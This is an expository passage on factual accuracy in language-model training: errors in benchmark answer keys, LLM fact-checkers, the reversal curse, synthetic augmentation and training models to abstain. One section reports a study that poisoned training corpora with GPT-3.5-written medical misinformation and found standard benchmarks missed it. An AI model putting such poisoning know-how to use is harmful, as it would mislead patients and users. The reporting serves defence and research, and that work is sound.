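For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. In three that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In 148 cases, the question, the reference answer or the automatic grader was at fault. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. The physicists also repaired 29 of the 50 questions, and discarded one, in a condensed matter theory benchmark written specially by experts.

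An audit that starts from a model's apparent failures misses errors that the model shares with the answer key. The shared wrong answer is marked correct, so nobody reviews the question. Training on a faulty key makes shared errors more likely.

Short factual questions can also contain errors after curation. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up a test in which every question already had sources from at least two people. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (about 12%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed. They also corrected some of the answers they kept, including dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

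Even a second clean-up can miss errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* used statistics to flag suspicious questions from the pattern of models' right and wrong answers. An expert reviewed them and found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

Errors in a test's answer key limit what any experiment on curation can show. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, and a model that scores 100% has learned the errors. Such a test can still show that one dataset is much better than another, but not that a model has stopped making false statements.

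### Errors that the curator's own tools add

Curators increasingly use language models to rewrite web pages or turn them into lists of facts. Semnani and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how often this introduces errors. They had GPT-4o split Wikipedia passages into 89,300 single facts, then used an automatic filter to select 1,880 that seemed to conflict with something else in Wikipedia. When people compared these with the original passages, they judged only 955 to be faithful.

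The filter picked out GPT-4o's mistakes along with Wikipedia's, because a misstated fact is likely to conflict with other articles. So GPT-4o didn't necessarily misstate half of everything it read. If all 925 rejected facts misrepresented their passages, they amount to about 1% of what GPT-4o extracted. The true rate could be higher, because nobody checked the facts that the filter didn't pick out. GPT-4o was given the source text, so it didn't need to recall anything. At a 1% error rate, extracting a billion facts would add 10 million false ones.

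Splitting a passage into separate facts can also remove the context that made them true. In Semnani and colleagues' tests, CLAIRE sometimes compared statements about different periods because the extracted facts had lost their dates. A curator can catch some of these mistakes by having a second model compare each rewrite with the original, as in DataOrchestra.

### What a fact-checker leaves and what it deletes

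Suppose a corpus contains a billion claims, and 2% of them are false. A checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, and the curator deletes every flagged claim.

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 980 million | 20 million |
| Deleted | 49 million | 18 million |
| Kept | 931 million | 2 million |

The share of false claims falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but 2 million false claims remain, and 73% of the deleted claims were true. True claims outnumber false ones so heavily that wrongly flagging even a small share of them deletes many. The checker would delete more false claims than true ones only if it wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the true claims.

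If the checker's mistakes were independent, running it again would leave 200,000 false claims and delete another 47 million true ones. They probably aren't independent, so more false claims would likely remain. The false claims that survive the first pass are often ones the checker has no evidence against, and it won't have any on the second pass either.

A 5% false-alarm rate is not especially pessimistic. In the random sample of 700 Wikipedia facts, CLAIRE flagged 21 of the 677 that had no confirmed contradiction, or about 3%. Many of its mistakes came from differences that a careful reader would accept. One article gave the value of a five-cent subway fare from 1904 as $2 in 2023 money, while another gave $1.70, perhaps because the first figure was rounded. CLAIRE also flagged translated titles and points on which historians legitimately disagree. On a harder test set, where 41% of the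 facts really were inconsistent, it was right 69.3% of the time.

People could review the claims that the checker flags. Semnani and colleagues' annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact, with CLAIRE's evidence in front of them. At that speed, reviewing all 67 million flagged claims would take about 3,600 years of full-time work and cost about $116 million at $16 an hour, the minimum that those annotators earned. A large AI company could perhaps afford that, and the review would save most of the 49 million true claims that were flagged. It wouldn't catch the 2 million false claims that the checker missed. Finding those would require reviewing the whole corpus, which would take about 54,000 years of work.

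#### Why rare facts suffer most

As with quality filtering, facts that appear only once are most at risk. This checker has a 5% chance of deleting such a fact completely. For a fact on five pages, the chance is about one in three million if the checker's errors are independent across pages.

The checker is also likely to make more mistakes about rare facts, because it has less to compare them with. It may find no second source for the piano tuner's birthday, for example. If it flags every unsupported claim, it will delete a large part of the long tail, but if it accepts such claims, it will let through every misprint that nobody else has corrected. It may also find a better-known person with the same name, as with the two Jonathan Brownings, and flag a correct date. Relying on a model's memory instead doesn't solve the problem, since Calderon and colleagues found that models recall obscure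 facts less reliably than popular ones.

If a curator deletes a true but rare fact, a base model asked about it tends to guess. A curator might do better to delete only claims that strong evidence contradicts, and to keep doubtful ones with a note about the doubt.

### How much false medicine it takes

People can also add errors to training data on purpose. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how little false medical text it takes to change what a model writes. They started with The Pile, a public training corpus with large collections of medical research, and had GPT-3.5 write articles containing medical misinformation.

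The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. Reviewers read hundreds of passages that the clean and poisoned models had written about medical topics. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

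The researchers then reduced the amount of false text, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the 2,000 false articles increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at the same proportion, over 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information. The 7% figure means little without a comparison, because a small model trained on clean text also makes medical errors.

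False text's share of the writing on the targeted topic matters more than its share of the whole corpus. The 60 medical topics in the main study appear in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, or 0.075% per topic on average. False text amounting to 0.001% of the corpus would equal more than 1% of the text on an average topic. For a rare drug, a few thousand false articles could outnumber the true ones.

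Even a respectable source can misstate a claim, as TechSpot's account does. It says the first experiments replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on one of the medical fields, but according to the supplement, those percentages refer to all the training text. Since the medical topics appear in only 4.5% of documents, the two descriptions differ by a factor of more than 20. The article is otherwise informative and well written, so a quality filter would probably keep it.

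Standard tests did not detect the poisoning. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on five medical benchmarks, which consist mainly of exam questions. These benchmarks cover the whole of medicine, while each attack concentrated on a few topics. Small models may also do so badly on medical exams that a little more misinformation hardly affects their scores. However, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored about as well on standard medical tests after fine-tuning on poisoned medical examples as it did after fine-tuning on clean ones.

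Alber and colleagues had more success checking what the models wrote. They extracted medical claims from each passage and looked them up in a database of relationships between diseases, treatments and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and the reported F1 score of 85.7% implies that about 80% of the flags were correct. But the database was compiled automatically from PubMed, so a treatment recommended in older PubMed articles could pass the check even if newer evidence has overturned it.

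### When a model repeats an error

A false statement in the training data doesn't always reach the user, because other pages may contain the right answer. Training encourages a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data. Suppose ten equally credible pages give a piano tuner's birthday, and only four are right. If the other six each have a different misprint, the correct date appears 40% of the time and each wrong date 10%. A model that learned these frequencies would be right if it always gave its most probable answer, but wrong 60% of the time if it sampled from its probabilities. If all six pages copied the same misprint, the wrong date would be the most probable answer, at 60%.

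The correct date therefore doesn't need a majority, as long as the errors are scattered. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers more than their frequency justifies. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. With equal numbers of each, a model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability.

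He measured the share

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible error).

Many earlier comparisons set the correct answer against just one wrong answer instead of every possible error, which makes a model look better at recognising truth than it is. In the birthday example, the correct date is four times as likely as any single misprint, even though the wrong dates together have most of the probability.

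Krestnikov's largest models had 3.08 billion parameters. Their results depended on the pattern of the errors:

| Errors in the training data | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| A random error for each problem | 56.6% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 49.3% |
| Errors that depend on a visible digit in the problem | 43.7% |

The models slightly preferred the correct solution when the errors were random. They showed no preference when the errors followed a single false rule, because a consistent false rule is as easy to learn as a true one. The figure in the last row may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a preference for the false one. Even when the errors were random, contradictory data left the models far less confident in the correct solution than clean data did.

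When the errors were consistent, models tended to prefer whichever answer was more common in the training data. Smaller models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the examples followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The pattern also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov copied Wikipedia paragraphs and swapped the names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both versions preferred the true one 46% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

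These experiments used small models and mostly artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. The main finding also had an exception, since the correct solution kept a small advantage over one type of consistent error. But the finding fits the way errors spread online. Many sites copy one source, and a widely copied mistake does not cancel out as scattered misprints partly do.

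Besides frequency, the style of a text can influence which claims a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts that disagreed about the facts. The models learned faster from formal text and text with few spelling mistakes, and favoured its version of the facts. Larger models showed this preference more clearly. Li and colleagues attribute it to the fact that text with these features usually agrees with the rest of the data. They could create new preferences and remove old ones by changing how often text with a given feature agreed with the majority.

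Favouring polished sources usually makes a model more accurate, since an encyclopedia is right more often than a badly spelled forum post. But the model may then repeat the encyclopedia's error when the forum post is right. Filters that favour polished writing could make this more likely by removing the post from the training data.

A curator with a limited budget for fact-checking should look first for errors that many reputable pages share. Counting how many pages agree won't reveal these errors, so the curator has to trace each claim back to its original source. For a claim about a piano tuner's birth, that source might be a birth certificate, if one can be found.

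## What adding data can and cannot cover

Suppose a curator finds the piano tuner's birth certificate and adds her date of birth to the corpus in one sentence. The training data now contain the answer, but a model trained on them may still get the question wrong, because models seldom learn a fact reliably from one sentence.

### Why one mention is often not enough

Each batch of training text changes a model's parameters slightly. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a rare fact causes few of these changes, and that later text often overwrites them. The model can also lower its average error on obscure people by predicting common answers, without storing anything about them. Even a stored fact may not reach the user, because many systems discard improbable words when they sample an answer, and the right name or date may be among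 them.

Repeating the same sentence helps less than one might expect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote each of them a six-sentence biography giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and asked them about the other half. The results depended on how the biographies varied:

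| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

The models in the first row could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered few questions about them correctly. Most of their correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large still failed after seeing every biography 1,350 times.

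To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. With fixed biographies, the classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before it. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta". A question that gives only the name doesn't include those other details. With varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier could read nearly all six facts before the biography had stated any of them, so the model had linked them to the name.

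Two further results are more encouraging for a curator. When only some of the invented people had varied biographies, the models also got better at answering questions about everyone else. So the many accounts of famous people on the web may help a model use the single account of an obscure person. Adding questions and answers about half the people to pretraining also helped, and the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly with only one biography per person. But question-answer pairs made up 80% of the entries in that experiment, far more than in an ordinary corpus. Neither effect is enough to close the gap in recall that Calderon and colleagues found between popular and obscure facts.

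### How much a model can hold

Facts also take up memory. One bit can store the answer to a yes-or-no question. A day of the year takes log₂(365), or about 8.5 bits, and a full date of birth takes about 16 bits if there are 200 possible years.

In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on up to 20 million invented people and calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together.

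By this measure, the earlier database of 20 million facts is small. At 16 bits each, the facts would fit into 160 million parameters, and writing each one out 1,000 times in ten words would take 200 billion words, which is easily feasible. The birth dates of all 8 billion people alive would fit into about 64 billion parameters, not counting their names. But writing each date out 1,000 times would take 80 trillion words, and that covers only one fact per person. For arbitrary facts, the amount of training can therefore become a problem before the size of the model does.

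Junk text in the corpus can reduce how many useful facts a model stores. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell twentyfold. Even with 1,000 exposures, the model stored slightly less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Mohri and colleagues' finding that junk does large models little harm may therefore not extend to rare facts. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, without removing the junk, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a source's domain name could serve the same purpose.

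### Facts that work in only one direction

Varied wording may not be enough if every version gives the parts of a fact in the same order. A model that has learned "Edith Marsh tunes the pianos at the opera house" may be unable to answer "Who tunes the pianos at the opera house?" Berglund and colleagues described this problem, called the reversal curse, in 2023.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse in terms of a model that is trained on a fact of the form "A has relation R to B" and then asked for A, given B and the inverse relation. The inverse has to be valid. "Every violin is an instrument" does not imply that every instrument is a violin, so a model is right not to reverse that sentence.

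The curse arises because most models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. The example sentence therefore trains a model to produce the opera house after Edith Marsh's name, but never her name after the opera house. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods helped only if the model had to predict the entity that came first in the original sentence. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of a single fact.

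A curator can get the same benefit by adding "The piano tuner at the opera house is Edith Marsh". If the model stores each direction separately, the extra sentence probably uses extra memory too.

Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, described earlier, seemed to show that models store such links but can't always retrieve them. The results are also compatible with one-way storage, because a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. A model can start from "Edith Marsh" and check where she works, which requires only the forward link. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, by letting a model generate candidate names and check each one.

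### Questions that need two facts

A model may also have to combine facts from different pages, as in the example of the tuner and the bridge. In October 2026, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues) tested this with questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" It used only questions for which the model had already answered each step correctly when asked separately, and turned off written reasoning.

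Recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of the two-step questions correctly from memory, and at most 12% of the four-step ones. When the prompt stated the facts, they got every two-step question right, even though the prompt used invented names and included 16 chains of irrelevant facts. So these models can combine two facts stated in the prompt, but often fail to combine two that they have learned.

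Redwood Research reported similar results for commercial models in January 2026. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. The ability seems to depend heavily on scale. A 2026 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got at most about half of some very simple two-step questions right even with the facts in the prompt, where guessing would have given a third.

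The model often finds the linking fact, such as the name of the film's director. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that later layers then fail to use it. Using a controlled corpus, Zhang and Chen found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) that a standard model answered almost no two-step questions if the linking entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. They designed models that could answer nearly all of these questions, but only when trained to predict the answers alone. When one of these models had to predict every word, as ordinary language models do, its accuracy rose and then declined.

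*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models could not combine two of the new facts, although they could sometimes combine a new fact with one they already had. They did well when they could write out the step. A curator who adds two related facts should therefore also add the conclusion that follows from them, unless the model will write out its reasoning before it answers.

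### From one document to hundreds

Nobody could write all these variations, reversals and conclusions by hand for a large corpus, so curators use language models to generate them. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, works as follows:

1. A language model, in this case GPT-4 Turbo, reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
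2. For each pair of entities, and each group of three, it rereads the document and writes a text about how they are related.
3. The developer continues pretraining another model on the generated texts, mixed with some ordinary text.

A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so it yields 1,330 new texts. Each has a different focus, so they vary more than repeated paraphrases would. In total, the method produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token in the original documents.

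Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this text, then tested it on 4,609 four-choice questions about the documents without providing the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents slightly lowered its accuracy, and training on paraphrases gave smaller gains that soon diminished. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so the smaller model's improvement can't have come entirely from information already in GPT-4.

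They also measured something closer to hallucination by asking models to summarise the documents from memory. When they asked for more detail, the model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added more correct claims and only a few more false ones.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta, 2025), a model reads a document and proposes ways to learn it, such as building a timeline, quizzing itself or linking new facts to familiar ones. It then writes a text using each strategy and is trained on these texts. The researchers compared this with simpler methods, using about 4 billion generated words for each method that created new text. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and on questions about companies' financial filings.

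| Training on the source documents | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Repeating the originals | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

The Active Reading row gives results for a version in which the model was told what kind of test to expect. Without that hint, the scores were 63.3% and 26.8%.

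The gain seems to come more from variety than from covering additional facts. In a sample of 100 questions, the generated question-answer pairs covered slightly more of the answers than the Active Reading texts did, but they were more repetitive. The 8-billion-parameter model also learned slightly more from its own generated texts than from those generated by a 70-billion-parameter model.

The Wikipedia result is also a best case, because Lin and colleagues trained the model on exactly the articles that contained the answers, about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Accuracy fell substantially when they included 4 or 16 times as many articles, but they recovered it by changing the learning rate and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text. Before those changes, one model generated the claim that Geoffrey Hinton had received an award in 2010, but he had won it in another year. The error was plausible because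 the source article mentioned him.

They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%. That nearly matched DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters. On two tests with less obscure questions, the gains were only 2 to 4 percentage points. Restating Wikipedia can thus help a model learn far more facts from it, but even with a trillion tokens of restated text, WikiExpert did not correctly answer about three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions.

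### Training directly on the answers

The most direct kind of augmentation adds the questions that a model gets wrong. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus mentions one brand's red shoes a thousand times more often than another brand's blue ones, the model may learn to call all shoes red. Their method collects the model's most common wrong answers to each type of question. It then trains the model to prefer the right answer to these, while continuing ordinary next-word training on the right answer.

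Their results are easy to misread. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B on PopQA, a set of about 13,000 questions that includes many obscure subjects:

| Training | ACC | HR | MRR | Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% | 15.2% | 12.4% |
| Preference training alone | 9.7% | 18.1% | 11.0% | 33.9% |
| Next-word training alone | 30.0% | 60.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| PretrainRL | 37.7% | 66.4% | 40.5% | 31.4% |

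ACC is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. HR ("hit ratio", not "hallucination rate") is the share of questions for which the right answer is among 50 candidates the model generates, so higher is better. MRR shows how high the right answer ranks among the candidates, with 100% meaning that it always comes first. Prob is the probability of the right answer, counting only questions with a hit, which is how preference training alone could have the highest Prob and the lowest ACC.

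Finding the correct answer among a model's 50 guesses is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. Liu, Lv and colleagues give the example "What is Yungay the capital of?", for which the correct answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th before training. A model could get that answer from the wording of the question. PopQA also asks for genres, countries and religions, and 50 guesses at these will often include the right answer.

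Liu, Lv and colleagues trained the models on the same question sets they used for testing, and they describe no held-out questions. The results therefore show how well the method teaches chosen answers, but provide little evidence about questions left out of the training data. Even on the training questions, the 4-billion-parameter model got 62% wrong and the 14-billion-parameter version got 37% wrong. The method also lowered the smaller model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 71.8% to 66.1%.

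### What more text and more parameters buy

In ordinary training, nobody selects the facts a model will be tested on. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models were much better at answering questions about entities that appeared in more training documents, and that larger models did better on rare facts. More recent work combines both effects in one formula.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 references they produced. They scored each reference from 0 to 1, according to whether it existed, had the right details and was relevant. For 16 models with known sizes and a conventional design, they fitted this formula:

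quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and it is steepest at a quality of 0.5, where its slope is 1/4. Near that point, ten times as many works on a topic should add about 0.46/4, or 0.12, to quality, and ten times as many parameters should add about 1.48/4, or 0.37.

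Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which give smaller gains, probably because they average in the flat ends of the curve. In these fits, tenfold more text on a topic raises quality by about 0.08, and tenfold more parameters within the Llama family raises it by about 0.22. Raising quality from 0.4 to 0.8 would then take 100,000 times as much text on the topic, or about 60 times as many parameters.

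The gains are smaller still for the rarest topics. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 32 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.04, and ten times as many works would raise that only to 0.06. The best model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the dropout topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

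These results support Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity is one reason models invent citations. The smallest models mostly filled in templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models could also recall less-cited papers. The papers Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

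The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality. Much of the rest must depend on how developers trained the models, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, only 0.05. The study is also observational, and S is only a proxy for how often a topic appears in the training data, which Smith and colleagues could not inspect. A new paper on malaria also gives the model another reference to learn, and may do little to reinforce the old ones. We therefore can't infer much from the slope for text about what happens when a curator restates the same facts, which raised accuracy from 7% to 66% in Lin and colleagues' tests.

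In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested whether developers have become better at getting facts into models of a given size. Li asked models 1,400 questions about facts that they cannot work out from other facts, ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. But across 100 models with known release dates, newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size.

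Developers have presumably improved their data over that period, so Li's result suggests that general improvements in curation have done little for rare facts. WikiExpert shows that a deliberate effort can do much more, at least for facts in one source.

### What restating a source can't supply

Augmentation restates what its sources already contain. Yang and colleagues say that EntiGraph "rearranges" knowledge instead of creating it, and they use a simple mathematical model to show how much rearranging can achieve.

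In this model, the source documents state links between randomly chosen pairs of entities. Each entity has, on average, λ stated links to others. The language model memorises the links it is trained on and infers no others. At each step, the generator picks two entities and looks for a chain of stated links from the first to the second. For example, if one page links A to B and another links B to C, the generator can write a text linking A to C. If there is no chain, it writes nothing.

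As the generator continues, the share of pairs that the model can link approaches a ceiling. When there are many entities, the ceiling is very close to (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). The ceiling depends only on the source:

| Average stated links per entity (λ) | Pairs that the generator can ever link |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 88% |

With two links per entity, 37% of the pairs stay unlinked no matter how much text the generator produces. Generating more text from the same documents only brings the model closer to linking the other 63%. Adding documents that state new links increases the share of pairs it can link.

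Real documents aren't random networks, and real models do infer some things, but the limit is, if anything, stricter for arbitrary facts. The piano tuner's birthday can't be inferred from other facts unless some page happens to connect it to a known date. If the sources don't contain the birthday, a generator can only recall it from another corpus it was trained on or guess, and guessing puts a false date into the new training data.

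Curators can check whether they need to add new documents or restate existing ones by sampling users' questions and looking for the answers in the corpus. If the answers are there and the model still gets the questions wrong, restating the documents is likely to help. If the answers are missing, someone has to find a new source.

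## Training a model to say it does not know

If no source records the piano tuner's birthday, curators cannot add it to the training data, but a model can still avoid a false answer by saying it does not know. Curators would have to find billions of facts to cover every question like this, whereas a model only has to recognise whether it has learned the answer to the question it is asked. It could do this even for questions that no curator has thought of.

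A lookup table can check whether it has an entry for a question and return "I don't know" if it doesn't. A neural network has no list of entries to check, and when asked for a date, it assigns a probability to every possible date whether or not it has learned the right one. Developers therefore have to train it to output "I don't know" when there are signs that it hasn't learned the answer.

### Labelling what a model does not know

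When a model should say it does not know depends on what that model has learned, so an ordinary set of questions and answers can't teach it to do this. A large model may have learned the date of a minor treaty when a small one has not. Developers therefore have to test what a model knows before they can write its training examples.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method of this kind in *R-Tuning*. It works as follows:

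1. Collect questions with reference answers.
2. Put each question to the model and compare its answer with the reference.
3. Separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
4. Write a training example for each question, consisting of the question, the reference answer and a statement of confidence. The statement is "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't.
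5. Fine-tune the model on all the examples.

A model can be trained to answer a question and then state whether it is sure, so a system can withhold the unsure answers. But the training examples labeled "unsure" still contain facts the model didn't know, and fine-tuning on such facts can encourage hallucination.

Asking each question only once also mislabels lucky guesses. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly, about one such question in ten will be labelled "I am sure". A curator could instead ask each question ten times and count a fact as known if at least eight answers are right. A fact that the model gets right 95% of the time would pass about 99% of the time, and a 10% guess would almost never pass. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference answers. It samples several answers to each question and labels the questions with the most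 varied answers as unsure.

A more elaborate pipeline appears in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the November 2026 technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence:

1. Software collects passages from openly licensed public sources and records where and when it found them.
2. A language model writes six questions about each passage, each with a short answer and a supporting quotation. Filters reject questions that reveal the answer or make sense only beside the passage, and another check compares the answer with the passage.
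3. A language model reviews each question and replaces the answer with "[IDK]" if it depends on a particular source or moment. Examples are the calories in a product and a current statistic with no date.
4. A model attempts each question four times, with a prompt that lets it abstain. The developers keep the correct answers and the abstentions, and discard the rest.

Unlike R-Tuning's "unsure" label, which depends on what the model knows, the "[IDK]" label depends on the question. No model can reliably answer "How many calories are in the chocolate bar?" until the user specifies the bar. Gaps in a model's own knowledge affect the data only when it attempts the questions, and the filter handles them badly. Suppose a model never abstains and makes 160 attempts at 40 questions, with a 10% chance of guessing correctly each time. The filter keeps the 16 or so correct guesses and discards the other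 144 or so, so the data contain successful guesses but no abstentions. R-Tuning would label about 36 of the same 40 questions "unsure".

It also matters which model makes the attempts. The K2 team generated its fine-tuning data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which come from other developers. If those models also attempted the abstention questions, some examples will contain correct answers that the K2 models never learned. Training on these examples could teach the K2 models to answer when they should abstain.

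### Scores that make guessing unprofitable

Reinforcement learning grades a model's own answers, so it can target what that particular model doesn't know. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

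p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The first version of the paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is the correct penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.)

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the other 40.

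| | Answers all 100 | Abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61 | 57 |
| Wrong answers | 39 | 3 |
| Score by accuracy alone | 61 | 57 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −56 | 48 |

The model that gives 13 times as many wrong answers scores higher on accuracy alone. The threshold reverses the order, but the cautious model still makes three mistakes, because it gets only 95% of the 60 familiar questions right. Raising t to 0.99 would deduct 99 points for each mistake, so answering those 60 questions would score 57 − 297 = −240, and the model would do best to answer nothing. Unless a model is certain of some answers, a scoring rule can eliminate its errors only by stopping it from answering at all.

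Most tests don't use penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

OpenAI's 2025 summary of the research compares two models on the SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two percentage points more accurate, but at t = 0.5, where a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, it scores −51 and the newer one −4.

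Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state the confidence threshold, t, because without it a model can't determine how cautious to be. An auditor could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as t rises. They call this behavioural calibration. It is easier to measure than the calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because the wording of an answer doesn't matter.

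#### What happens when developers train on such rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the same as setting the confidence threshold t to 0.5. They report 28.9% less hallucination than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

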